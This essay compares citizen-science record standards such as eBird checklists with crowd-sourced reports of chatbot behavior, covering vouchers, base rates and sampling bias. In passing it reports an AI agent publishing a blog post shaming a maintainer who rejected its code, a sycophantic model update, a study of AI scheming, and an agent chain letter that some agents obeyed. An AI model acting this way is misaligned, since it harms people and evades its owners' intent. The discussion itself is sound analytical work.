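# Citizen-science observation standards as a model for crowd-sourced reports about AI chatbots

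## What makes an amateur record usable, and what chatbot reports leave out

Citizen science is research in which people who are not professional scientists do some or all of the work. In ecology, volunteers record which plants and animals they find and where. One of the largest such projects is eBird, an online database of bird sightings. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology and the National Audubon Society, a US conservation organization, launched it in 2002. It passed 2 billion observations in June 2025, according to Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026). Researchers use it to map where species live and how common they are.

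People who use AI chatbots also publish observations, as screenshots of odd, alarming or impressive replies and sometimes as whole conversations. Some of these posts have alerted companies to real faults. But unlike a thousand eBird lists, which can give a fair idea of how often birders encounter a given bird in a given region, a thousand of these posts can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot does anything.

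The table compares one record of each kind. The checklist is a real one from the sample data in eBird's guide for analysts. The screenshot is an invented but typical example in which someone asks a chatbot app in English how to bake bread, the answer switches to Spanish halfway through, and the user posts a picture of it.

| Field | eBird checklist | Posted screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A party of 11, with identifiers for the registered observers | A username, possibly of someone who reposted the picture |
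| Where | Bondsview Road, Macon, Georgia, with coordinates | The name of an app |
| When | 15 April 2023, starting at 08:18 | The date of the post |
| What | Wood Thrush | A reply that changes language |
| How many | One bird | One reply |
| Effort | 57 minutes, 2.8 km, all species reported | Nothing |

The checklist records that eleven people covered 2.8 km in 57 minutes and found one Wood Thrush, though more may have been present. The party also declared that it had listed every species it could detect and identify, so a species missing from the list is one it did not detect or could not identify. Anyone can combine the checklist with other spring lists from the same county and calculate the share that include a Wood Thrush.

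A stranger who trusts the screenshot learns that some version of the chatbot, under some conditions, produced such a reply once. That can be worth knowing, especially if nobody thought it possible. But the screenshot doesn't show whether the behavior occurs in one conversation in three or one in a million.

The "who" field gives credit and also helps analysts find duplicate records. Birders on the same outing can share a checklist, which leaves several copies in the database, linked by a common identifier. When eBird's analysts merged these copies, the Georgia file shrank from 1,249,905 checklists to 1,120,132. Nobody can reliably do the same for a screenshot that has been reposted a few hundred times.

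### Why eBird's founders wanted a common form

Birders kept careful records long before eBird launched in 2002. *Introducing eBird*, the article by Fitzpatrick, Gill and colleagues that announced the project, described closets full of notebooks, index cards and diaries. People at birding institutions kept hearing about "my late-uncle's bird records" and knew how valuable such records could be, but could not use them.

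The records were hard to access because the notes were privately held and journals had room for only the most noteworthy sightings. Most sightings were never shared because observers assumed that those of common birds had no value, so the collected records were a poor guide to how common species were doing.

eBird's answer was a central database with six core fields: who, where, when, what species, how many, and effort, which meant an estimate of such things as time spent and distance traveled. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reckoned that a typical birder would need 5 to 15 minutes to enter a day's observations. Older volunteer projects such as the Christmas Bird Count worked with specific protocols in narrow windows of time. The new one took lists from any place on any day of the year, with regional experts to check the surprising entries.

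Even with the form, most observations come from close to roads, and some birders upload only the species they find interesting, according to the eBird case study in *Bit by Bit*, a book on social research.

Chatbot users have less of an access problem than birders did in 2002, because many of their observations are public from the start, though scattered. They still have the full selection problem, since people rarely post ordinary responses, such as a bread recipe that came back in English as expected.

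### Terms for describing a record

An *opportunistic report* is a record that someone makes because something caught their attention, without planning to observe or recording the occasions when nothing did. A driver who notes an owl on a fence post has made one, and so has the person with the bread recipe. A *complete checklist* is a record of everything the observer could identify during an outing or session. If a complete list from Macon has no owl on it, the party detected no owl. The chatbot equivalent would be a log of every conversation in a week, including the unremarkable ones.

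*Effort* is the amount of searching behind a record. It is measured in time, distance and number of observers for birds, and the chatbot equivalents are sessions, turns and retries. A user who regenerates an answer forty times to get a funny one, and posts only that answer, leaves out how many tries it took.

A search that does not find its target is a *non-detection*. In its guide for analysts, eBird prefers this word to "absence" because a bird may be present but silent or hidden. How strong the evidence from a non-detection is depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that an observer records something that is there, which for birds varies with species, season and habitat. For a chatbot, suppose the bread question brings a half-Spanish answer in 2 percent of independent tries. A careful user who tries ten times has a 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, chance of never seeing one. Ten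 tries therefore have a detection probability of only about 18 percent, so a reply of "I tried it and it works fine for me" is weak evidence against the original post.

A *false positive* is a record of something that was not there, as when an observer mistakes one thing for another. Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave the example of a beginner who sees an Oregon Junco and reports a Brambling, a finch that would be a notable find in North America. In the bread recipe example, a report of a spontaneous change of language would be a false positive if the user had told the app a month earlier to help with Spanish practice and forgotten.

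The *denominator* is the number of occasions on which a behavior could have been seen. In the October 2023 release, Georgia had 41,432 Wood Thrush records. That count means little without the state's total of 1,120,132 checklists, about 3.7 percent of which included the thrush. This percentage is crude because it mixes all seasons and includes incomplete lists. For the language-switching chatbot, there may be fifty screenshots, but no one knows how many bread questions users asked.

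Finally, a *voucher* is evidence that others can examine, such as a specimen, a photograph, a sound recording or a full transcript. The database accepted the Macon thrush without one, but a rare species would have needed more evidence. A screenshot is a weak voucher because it is easy to fake and usually cuts off whatever came before the reply.

### The conditions behind a chatbot's reply

The text before a reply matters because chatbot users are not all observing the same fixed thing. The underlying model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it and repeats. The same question can therefore get different replies a minute apart, and a strange reply may have no special cause.

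The model can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update about a week later after users complained of its flattery (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). Two people who compared their experiences of ChatGPT that month may have used different versions of the model.

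The model runs within a *harness*: the system prompt (standing instructions that the company writes and the user seldom sees), any memory of past conversations, tools such as web search, and settings. A stored note that the user is learning Spanish could fully explain the bread recipe, and so could a request five messages earlier in the same conversation. The user can scroll back to that request but often can't see the system prompt or the exact model version, and an app may not show which stored notes went into a given reply. Even an honest and careful reporter may therefore lack information that a stranger would need.

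Researchers who run a controlled audit can settle much of this in advance. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) lists the nine models tested, from GPT-4o to Grok 4. One of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the main model used to simulate the user, for up to ten turns. Each run used separate requests, no conversation had access to the text of any other, and the software stored every message in a structured file, so an outsider can count the runs. However, the auditors reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that relays programmed requests to many companies' models. They therefore did not test the consumer apps, whose memory and hidden instructions are part of what ordinary users encounter.

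Full transcripts from ordinary users supply some of the missing information. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension through which 26 college students sent 206 reports on their own ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. The form had five fields: a description, the purpose, how the conversation went, a satisfaction score from 1 to 5, and a share link to the whole conversation. It had no field for the model version, memory or settings. The analysis excluded 12 reports because their share links no longer worked, a risk for any evidence kept only on a company's server.

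The same pilot showed that a transcript may not reveal problems the user noticed. One student went through 16 follow-up exchanges, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and wrote that about a tenth of it was inaccurate, including citations. Ojewale and colleagues found nothing in the transcript that marked it as a failure.

### What heavy users notice

The best argument for taking amateur reports seriously is what enthusiasts know about chatbots. Some spend long hours probing them out of interest. They continue one conversation for hundreds of turns, compare versions, and share transcripts on forums, X and Discord. Like keen birders, they are already observing without being paid.

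In 2021 Shen, DeVos and colleagues introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for a related activity, in which people come to question a system's faulty behavior through ordinary use. Lam, Gordon and colleagues argued for it in *End-User Audits* (2022) on the grounds that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of, while users are present where auditors are not and see effects that auditors miss.

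The best-documented example is Twitter's automatic photo cropping. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, noticed that the crop kept favoring his face in a picture of himself and a Black colleague, even after he flipped the image and changed the order. Other users then tested it by putting Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell far apart in one tall image, so that the crop could show only one face, and trying both men in both positions. The crop appeared to favor McConnell either way. Swapping the positions was a proper control, which amateurs came up with in an informal thread. Researchers later measured the disparity more rigorously, and Twitter removed the algorithm in May 2021.

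Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied this case and three others using 17,984 tweets, 1,800 of which they coded by hand. Some tweets proposed explanations or supplied evidence, while others spread the news, gave context or expressed anger. Li and colleagues concluded that spreading the news and expressing anger seemed especially important for getting companies and authorities to respond, so the posts that create the most pressure may not be the most useful as data. They also chose the four cases partly for their visibility, so the study doesn't establish how often users raise false alarms.

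Slow change is the clearest example of something that chatbot users can notice and short tests miss. Dai and colleagues point to Reddit threads about people whose "spiritual delusions" appeared to grow out of weeks of talking with ChatGPT. An audit that stops after ten turns would miss this. They also note that news of a funny or shocking fault that affects everyone will spread, but news of a dull one that hurts a small group may not. In a related analysis of posts on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum, they found that accounts of using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Without figures on actual use, they could not tell how common such use was.

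Most of this research is about ordinary users. An enthusiast who has spent a thousand hours with one model may well notice more, but may also have learned to steer it towards interesting replies without meaning to. This makes the record of earlier turns even more important.

### From unstructured to structured projects

Ecologists classify volunteer projects by how much they plan observations, or at least record how they were made. In *Improving big citizen science data*, Callaghan, Rowley and colleagues (2019) describe a continuum with iNaturalist, where people upload observations of whatever organisms they come across, at the unstructured end. eBird is semi-structured. Birders go where and when they like, but they state the type of survey, the effort and whether the list is complete. The UK Butterfly Monitoring Scheme is structured. According to *Large-bodied birds are over-represented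 in unstructured citizen science data*, structured projects prescribe where and when to sample and mostly rely on trained and experienced volunteers.

Planned surveys can record species that casual observers miss. *Citizen science initiatives document biodiversity baselines at an urban lake* compares iNaturalist posts from 2008 to 2021 at a lake in Iowa with a later study built around 48 hours of directed surveys. The earlier posts included 17 confirmed observations of arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives), covering 13 species, while the later study had 252 observations covering 84 species. The number of bird species did not rise, with 47 in the earlier posts and 42 in the later study. Passers-by had apparently been recording birds but overlooking most arthropods, so anyone who read the earlier posts as a description of the lake would have thought it had few insects.

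Unstructured records can still be made carefully. *Decision-making of citizen scientists when recording species observations* reports a survey of almost 900 recorders, using Germany as a case study. People with more experience and knowledge, such as members of natural history societies, were more inclined to make planned searches, and on those searches they typically reported every species. But most unstructured records reach researchers without any note of the method. Some chatbot enthusiasts probably test just as methodically, but if they post only the striking result, readers cannot tell whether it came from careful testing or chance.

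Most public chatbot reports belong at the unstructured end. The MonitrLLM pilot moved some way towards the middle, with a common form and a transcript for each report, but it did not get as far as eBird. The students chose which conversations to report, and the form had no field for how many they left out. About 23 percent of the 194 usable reports described a failure, but the share among all the students' conversations could be higher or lower. A field for the number of conversations each student had held since the last report would have given at least a minimum rate of noticed failures.

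The record has to be filled in at the time of the conversation. Callaghan and colleagues write that, for biological records, statistical methods can reduce some biases for some questions, but only better collection can increase the information in the data. Someone who gathers last year's screenshots has only what people happened to keep, and no later analysis will recover the ordinary conversations that nobody posted.

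## Single sightings and single transcripts

Someone has to decide which records to believe before they can be pooled, and single surprising reports are the hardest to judge. One case from astronomy and two from ornithology show how such reports have misled scientists. Amateurs played a part in each case, but they were not solely responsible for any of the mistakes.

### The canals of Mars

In 1877, when Mars came unusually close to Earth, the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli began to draw a network of fine straight lines across its surface. He called them *canali*, which can mean channels or canals. Schiaparelli was a professional who directed the Brera Observatory in Milan. Percival Lowell, who did most to spread the idea that intelligent beings had dug the canals, is harder to classify as a professional or an amateur. He was a wealthy Bostonian who came to astronomy late and built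 his own observatory at Flagstaff, Arizona, in 1894. But in his second book on the planet, *Mars and Its Canals*, he listed himself as director of the observatory and non-resident professor of astronomy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

People had sensible reasons to believe in the canals on Mars. For some years only Schiaparelli could see them, but then other observers began to confirm his results. Observers at Lowell's observatory made 917 drawings of the planet between May 1894 and April 1895. A reviewer in the Edinburgh Review noted that Lowell's team had run many experiments to guard against error, and that people who studied the drawings independently had produced substantially the same maps.

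E. Walter Maunder, an astronomer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, suspected that the eye was merging details too small to see separately. In *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars*, Evans and Maunder described 13 experiments they ran between July 1902 and May 1903 to find out whether unbiased people would see canal-like lines where none existed. Their observers were boys from the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, mostly aged 12 to 14, who knew nothing about Mars. Usually about twenty boys at a time sat between 15 and 62 feet from a disc three to six inches wide and copied it. They had to draw everything they could see and were sure of, and nobody mentioned lines to them.

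In four of the experiments, the disc had small dots and short winding marks but no canals. Boys near the front could just make out the true shapes of some marks. Boys a little farther back could not separate the marks and drew straight lines instead. In the pooled results, the two boys at 15 feet drew an average of 2 canals each, the three at 25½ feet averaged 5, and the eleven at 37½ feet averaged 1.3 because most could not see the small marks at all.

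The boys' mistakes also matched one another. Three of them drew the same short canal where the disc had no line. Overall, Evans and Maunder found more agreement about the canals than about the broad features that were on the disc. The best draftsmen tended to draw the most canals, and boys became more likely to see them with practice. Observers' skill, experience and agreement had all counted as evidence for the Martian canals, but the Greenwich boys showed all three while drawing lines that did not exist.

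In one experiment, which served as a control, the disc did have canals on it, and ten of eleven boys drew them without difficulty. People can see a line much thinner than the smallest dot they can see, so Evans and Maunder reasoned that if Mars had lines like those on the maps, every observer would see them and there would be no controversy.

The experiments proved that careful people can see canals that are not there. They could not prove what was on Mars, although Evans and Maunder declared the lines "non-existent". In *First photographs of the canals of Mars*, Lowell answered the doubters with photographs, which he presented as "objective proof" for the world at large, remarking that the observers themselves did not need it. The images were tiny and did not end the argument. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi, using a larger telescope at Meudon near Paris, saw the lines break up into irregular detail.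 In 1965 the spacecraft Mariner 4 sent back pictures that showed craters and no canals.

### The Hastings Rarities

A record can also be false when the thing observed is real. Between 1892 and 1930, collectors and birdwatchers reported unusually many rare birds from within 20 miles of Hastings, on the south coast of England. Many of the dead birds passed through the shop of George Bristow, a taxidermist in neighboring St Leonards. His customers wanted birds that had died in Britain, so they were paying partly for the place of death.

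There were bodies to examine, and local naturalists, some of them respected experts, inspected roughly half of them freshly dead or newly mounted. Such an inspection can establish the species and, up to a point, how recently the bird died, but not where it died. Even so, the records entered the standard books. Letters between Bristow and Harry Witherby, a leading ornithologist and editor, show that there were private doubts by 1916. The British Trust for Ornithology (BTO) holds the letters.

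In August 1962 the journal *British Birds* published the case against the records. Max Nicholson and James Ferguson-Lees went through the documents, and the statistician John Nelder analyzed the numbers. Nicholson and Ferguson-Lees rejected 595 records, 542 specimens and 53 sightings of live birds. By the usual count, this removed 29 species or subspecies from the British List, the official list of birds found in the country.

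In *A statistical examination of the Hastings Rarities*, Nelder compared the Hastings area in 1895–1924 with the same area in the next thirty years and with the rest of Kent and Sussex in both periods. He counted birds of one species found within five miles and seven days of each other as a single occurrence. He then sorted the occurrences by how many English records each species had in the standard handbook.

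| | Under 20 English records | 20 to 99 records | More common | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings, 1895–1924 | 243 (47%) | 108 (21%) | 165 (32%) | 516 |
| All other areas and periods | 125 (25%) | 119 (24%) | 255 (51%) | 499 |

Nearly half of the early Hastings occurrences were of the rarest birds, compared with a quarter elsewhere. Nelder tested this difference with a chi-squared test, which gives a larger value the more the proportions in two sets of counts differ. For a table of this shape, chance alone produces a value above 6 about 5 percent of the time, and the Hastings value was 57.4. The other five combinations of area and period, including the Hastings area after 1924, did not differ significantly from one another.

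Nelder had chosen Hastings because of its most striking figure, the total of 516. A test on that total would have been invalid, so he looked instead for patterns that had played no part in his choice, such as group size. Of the 243 occurrences of the rarest birds at Hastings, 24 involved more than two individuals, compared with 1 of 125 elsewhere.

Bristow's defenders reasonably reply that Hastings had competitive collectors, a long-established taxidermist and a network of local men who brought him unfamiliar birds, a combination found nowhere else in Kent or Sussex. If the collectors chased and published the rarest species while ignoring the others, they could have skewed the proportions without any fraud. The accusers defended their case in *The Hastings Rarities again* (1969), but by then accepted that up to about 250 of the 542 specimens might be genuine. Nobody has shown how Bristow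 or anyone else could have brought in fresh foreign birds undetected for decades, including during the First World War.

The statistics show that the Hastings records as a group came about differently from records elsewhere, but they don't identify the culprit or the false records. The BTO notes that most of the deleted species have since returned to the British List because of other records, and that the number of fraudulent records may never be known. Once ornithologists could no longer trust where the specimens came from, they had to discard genuine records along with false ones.

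The naturalists who examined the birds were mostly amateurs. If the accusation is right, their main mistake was trusting a professional dealer about where the birds had died, rather than misidentifying them. Editors and reference-book authors repeated the mistake.

### The ivory-billed woodpecker

The ivory-billed woodpecker was a very large black-and-white bird of old forests in the southeastern United States and Cuba. *The 'Lord God bird' is gone* (White, 2021) dates the last indisputable U.S. sighting to 1944, in Louisiana. In February 2004, Gene Sparling, an amateur naturalist, was kayaking through a swamp in eastern Arkansas and saw a woodpecker that didn't look like the common pileated woodpecker, which is similar in size. He described it on a canoe club's website.

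Two experienced ivory-bill searchers read the description, went out with him and reported seeing the bird. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology then organized a large search. That April a video camera caught a few blurred seconds of a woodpecker flying away. In 2005 *Science* published a paper announcing that the species had survived. Its lead author was John Fitzpatrick, then director of the Cornell Lab, who was also the lead author of the article that introduced eBird.

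The claim rested on several sightings and the video, and it had the support of a famous institution and a leading journal. Within a month, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which administers the protection of endangered birds, publicized the government's response in *Fish and Wildlife Service, Partners Announce Formation of Ivory-billed Woodpecker Recovery Team* (2005).

In 2006 *Science* published a rebuttal by David Sibley, who wrote a leading field guide, and three colleagues. An ivory-bill has white along the rear of the wing, while a pileated woodpecker has white towards the front of the underside and a dark rear edge. Sibley's group argued that the blurred white in the video could be the underwing of a pileated. Fitzpatrick's team rejected this reading in the same issue. Years of further searching in Arkansas produced no clear photograph.

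The ivory-billed woodpecker's official status is still unsettled. In 2021 the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed removing it and 22 other species from the endangered list because they were extinct. The Los Angeles Times article *Ivory-billed woodpecker, 22 other species are now extinct, U.S. says* (2021) reported the proposal as if it were final. But when the agency removed 21 of the species in October 2023, it left the ivory-bill on the list. Ramirez's *The ivory-billed woodpecker will not be listed as extinct* reported that the delay came months after people shared grainy photos and videos said to show the bird in Louisiana. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *National Workplan to Address Downlisting and Delisting Recommendations* (2026) still lists the species as endangered and schedules a final decision for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. The agency may then remove the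 species from the list or withdraw the proposal.

The long delay is not evidence that the bird survives. The agency judged the possible sightings to be inconclusive or misidentified, according to KUAF (2023), an Arkansas public radio station. Steven Latta, who runs conservation and field research at Pittsburgh's National Aviary, disagrees and says he has seen an ivory-bill himself (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Scientists debate protections over endangered bird*).

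Sparling's part in this was close to ideal. He noticed something odd, described it in public and let people with more experience check it. If anyone made a serious mistake, it was the professionals, who announced the survival of a species on the basis of evidence that an ordinary woodpecker might explain. Nobody has proved that the bird in the video was a pileated woodpecker, but the claim faded because nobody found better evidence for it.

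### Why rare claims attract false reports

A small error rate can produce a steady supply of false reports of ivory-billed woodpeckers. Suppose 100,000 birders each go on one outing, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of mistaking another bird for an ivory-bill. Even if the species is extinct and every birder is honest, they will send in about 100 reports after each round of outings. The other 99,900 or so, who saw nothing unusual, have no reason to write in.

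The same error rate does little harm for a common bird. Let *p* be the share of outings on which the bird is present, *d* the probability of detecting it when it is present, and *f* the probability of a false report when it is absent. The share of reports that are true is then *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table uses 100,000 outings, *d* = 0.5 and the same error rate, *f* = 0.001.

| Bird present on | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
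|---|---|---|---|
| 1 outing in 5 | 10,000 | 80 | 99% |
| 1 outing in 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 1 outing in 100,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| No outings | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The observers are equally careful in every row, and only the rarity of the bird changes. So an observer's good record with common species is a poor reason to accept their report of a very rare one.

McKelvey, Aubry and Schwartz (2008), in *Using anecdotal occurrence data for rare or elusive species*, described three cases in which biologists misunderstood a species because they had treated anecdotes as evidence. They recommended stricter standards for records of rare species and asked professional societies to write them for each group of animals. The press release *Reliance on unverifiable observations hinders successful conservation of wildlife species* (2008) describes this as a gradient, with more rigorous evidence required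 for rarer species. For rare species, McKelvey wanted verifiable physical evidence before anyone concluded that the species was present. He still considered anecdotes useful as preliminary data, such as early warnings that a population was declining. As an example of evidence that met the standard, the release cites remote-camera photographs from February 2008 of a wolverine in the central Sierra Nevada of California, where biologists had believed the species extinct since 1922.

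Errors in sighting records are often biased in the same direction, so they may not cancel out as records accumulate. Aubry, Raley and McKelvey (2017), in *The importance of data quality for generating reliable distribution models*, studied maps of suitable habitat for the fisher, a rare relative of the weasel, in the Pacific states. The model built from unscreened records seemed to mix fisher habitat with that of the Pacific marten, a similar animal that is still fairly common in the mountains. More records of the same sort would have made the wrong map look better supported. Aubry and colleagues concluded that accurate identification mattered far more than how widely the records were spread.

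For the same reason, a second witness may add less evidence than it seems to. Two birders who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of error will both be wrong once in a million joint outings only if their errors are independent. The errors of two people who watch the same pileated woodpecker in the same bad light are not independent, and neither were those of the Greenwich boys who all looked at the same blurred dots. Similar replies to fifty chatbot users who copied a prompt from one viral post are also closer to one observation than to fifty.

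A graded standard could work for chatbots too. Invented citations are a familiar fault, so a user's description of one is probably enough for most purposes. A claim that a chatbot threatened a user without provocation should come with the whole conversation and as much detail about the settings as possible.

Because a model draws its replies at random, a report of a rare reply can be true and still be little evidence of how the model usually behaves. If a reply has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a conversation and users hold 100 million conversations, it will appear about 100 times. Ornithologists have a similar problem with vagrants, birds that have strayed far outside their usual range. A genuine sighting of a vagrant is not evidence of a local population.

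### What a voucher proves

A voucher lets other people check an identification, and sometimes they reach a different verdict. In May 1998 birders photographed and filmed what they took for a Slender-billed Curlew, a critically endangered wading bird, at Druridge Bay in northeast England. The sighting became the only accepted British record of the species. Fifteen years later two committees reviewed the evidence and decided that features once considered diagnostic were not reliable enough to confirm the identification. The British Ornithologists' Union's *Changes to the British List (Dec 13)* (2013) announced that the species had been removed.

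Readers of a transcript rarely need to identify anything, since the words are on the page. The difficulty is closer to the one at Hastings. Just as a specimen proves that someone had a dead bird, an authentic transcript proves that a system produced certain words, but it does not establish what led the system to produce them.

A forgotten note about Spanish practice could explain the bread recipe. Similarly, a stored instruction to play a machine afraid of being switched off could make a chatbot respond to "How are you today?" with dread. Every visible word of that conversation would be genuine, but a reader would see nothing that explained the reply.

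Some researchers treat official share links, which open a copy of a conversation on the chatbot company's own website, as a much stronger voucher than screenshots. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected chatbot transcripts from X to look for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals. They write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is roughly right for the visible text, because the person who posts the link does not control the page, whereas anyone with an image editor can alter a screenshot.

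The claim does not hold for the whole conversation, because a shared page may omit some of what shaped the replies. ChatGPT's share feature, for example, has kept a user's custom instructions private. The system prompt and memories from other chats are normally missing too. Many apps also let users rewrite an earlier message and generate a new answer. If the shared page contains only the final version, a reader can't tell how many attempts came before it. A share link can show whether someone typed a fake reply into a picture, but it may not show what caused the reply. Links can also stop working, as some did in the MonitrLLM pilot.

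Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that a report can mislead even when its transcript is authentic, because users exaggerate or mistake ordinary errors for scheming, and they added checks for this when they sorted the posts. Further evidence can also help in judging a report, as their highest-scoring case shows. An AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After the project rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer maintainer. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which did not explicitly call for such behavior.

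That disclosure makes the case much stronger than a screenshot of the blog post alone would. Readers still depend on the owner for a complete account of what the agent received, and a prompt can encourage aggression without mentioning it. But readers can at least examine the most obvious alternative explanation, which they can't do with most viral transcripts.

Running the same prompt again in a fresh account can help when the original settings are unknown. If the behavior appears repeatedly, a private instruction from the original user can't be the whole explanation. If it doesn't appear, the result is harder to interpret, because the behavior may be rare or the company may have changed the model since the first report. For a reply that comes up in 2 percent of independent tries, a tester needs 149 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

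### Human direction on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum like Reddit but meant for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026, and soon produced many single sightings. People shared screenshots of agents claiming to be conscious, founding a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and announcing the end of humanity. Even Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's director of AI, was impressed, calling the site "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

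Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to find out how much of this came from people. Many of the agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals of four hours or more to read the forum and perhaps post. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person keeps prompting should post irregularly. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. The result is 0 for perfectly regular posting and about 1 for posting at random times.

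Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which Li treated as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8 percent scored above 1, a sign of human influence, and the rest fell in between. Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes. None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. The earliest posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the middle range. After a shutdown of the site, that theme's share of posts fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" matched a phrase in the platform's instructions. The evidence on secret languages was mixed.

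That last finding is less decisive than it sounds, because only four of the six first posters could be scored on timing. Only 15.3 percent of all scored agents counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847^4 ≈ 0.51). The earliest post to contain a keyword may also be unrelated to the screenshots that later went viral. For example, the first "consciousness" post in the data discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

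Irregular timing can have other causes, such as faulty hosting, and neither the content of the posts nor the details of the agents' owners was significantly associated with it. Li's main check on the method was therefore the shutdown, which lasted 44 hours and reset every agent's login. But the paper gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. In one, human-operated agents did, because their owners were there to log them in again. In the other, autonomous agents did, because they needed no manual work. The timing evidence is suggestive, but it can't establish who wrote a particular post.

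Li also summarizes more direct findings. The security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected, with about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that the exposed system let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. Stewart's work is the most useful for judging a single screenshot because it traces that screenshot to its source.

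*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes another viral pattern, a chain letter for agents. The message contained instructions to post in a forum called m/askmoltys, copy the invitation into all future posts and save the rule in memory. The timeline showed that seven accounts, probably run by one person, posted in sync and produced the great majority of the messages. Some other agents obeyed, but there was no sign that their copies recruited anyone else, and their posts stopped when the seven accounts stopped. A reader who saw a few of the posts without the timeline might have thought that the idea was spreading by itself from agent to agent.

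Even an agent that posts on its own schedule has some human direction. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some tightly and some loosely. A screenshot of a religious post doesn't include these files, so a reader can't tell whether the owner asked for a prophet or the model arrived at the religion from a much vaguer description. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues that public traces alone can't establish how much of such behavior comes from human prompting and how much from agent autonomy.

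The forum still has some value as evidence. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and reports many of the statistical regularities found in human communities. These patterns describe activity on the site regardless of who directed it. A researcher who wanted to find out whether an agent came up with a particular manifesto unprompted would need the agent's configuration files and the messages its owner sent before the post appeared.

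## Large collections of unplanned reports

Few people who post a strange chatbot reply can or will share the configuration files behind it, so researchers who want more evidence usually collect more posts. This reduces random error, so an average of 10,000 reports is about ten times as precise as an average of 100. But it doesn't correct errors that many of the reports share, such as confusing martens with fishers.

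Suppose that in one month a chatbot gives 1,000 users an absurd poem and 5,000 users a wrong date. If one in 100 users who get a poem post it, but only one in 1,000 who get a wrong date do, there will be 10 posts about poems and 5 about dates. With a hundred times as many users, there would be 1,000 posts about poems and 500 about dates. Someone who counted the posts would still wrongly conclude that absurd poems were more common than wrong dates, and would be much more confident because there were more posts.

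### Birds that are easy to photograph

When two projects record the same birds in different ways, ecologists can measure how the collections differ. *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data* compares iNaturalist with eBird across the contiguous United States from January 2010 to May 2019. The researchers used only complete eBird checklists, from outings that lasted 5 to 240 minutes and covered no more than 5 km. They had 255,727,592 observations from eBird and 1,107,224 from iNaturalist. They dropped species that appeared on fewer than 1 percent of a state's checklists, which left 507 species.

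For each state, the researchers fitted a line that predicted a species' iNaturalist count from its eBird count, with both counts on a logarithmic scale. A species above the line had more iNaturalist observations than expected from its eBird count. They then tested whether body mass, typical flock size, color, and conservation status (a stand-in for commonness) explained how far each species lay from the line.

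Heavy birds and birds that gather in flocks were overrepresented in iNaturalist observations. The evidence that common species were also overrepresented was weaker, and color made no detectable difference. The estimate for body mass was 0.049 on base-10 logarithmic scales, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.073. This means that a bird ten times as heavy as another gets about 12 percent more iNaturalist observations than expected, a modest bias with strong evidence behind it. Across species, eBird counts explained about 90 percent of the variation in iNaturalist counts, so species ranked in much the same order in the unplanned photographs as in the checklists.

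Individual species can still be heavily over- or underrepresented. In New York, the species with the largest shortfalls on iNaturalist were the Marsh Wren, American Crow, Warbling Vireo, Least Flycatcher and Willow Flycatcher, all of which birders identify largely by sound. The largest surpluses were for the House Sparrow, American Robin, Palm Warbler and Northern Mockingbird, which are easy to see. An iNaturalist observer usually has to photograph a bird as well as find it. Size seems to matter mainly because it makes a bird easier to photograph, since the crow is big and none of the four surplus species is.

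Chatbot users who want to post about a fault have a similar problem. One screenshot can show an insulting reply, but it can't show a chatbot becoming slightly more agreeable every week. If people mostly share what fits in a screenshot, even a huge collection will underrepresent slow changes, just as iNaturalist underrepresents Marsh Wrens.

The comparison is limited because, as the researchers point out, eBird is not a true count of birds either. Birders may favor colorful species on both platforms, in which case comparing the two would show no effect of color.

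### Trends and timing

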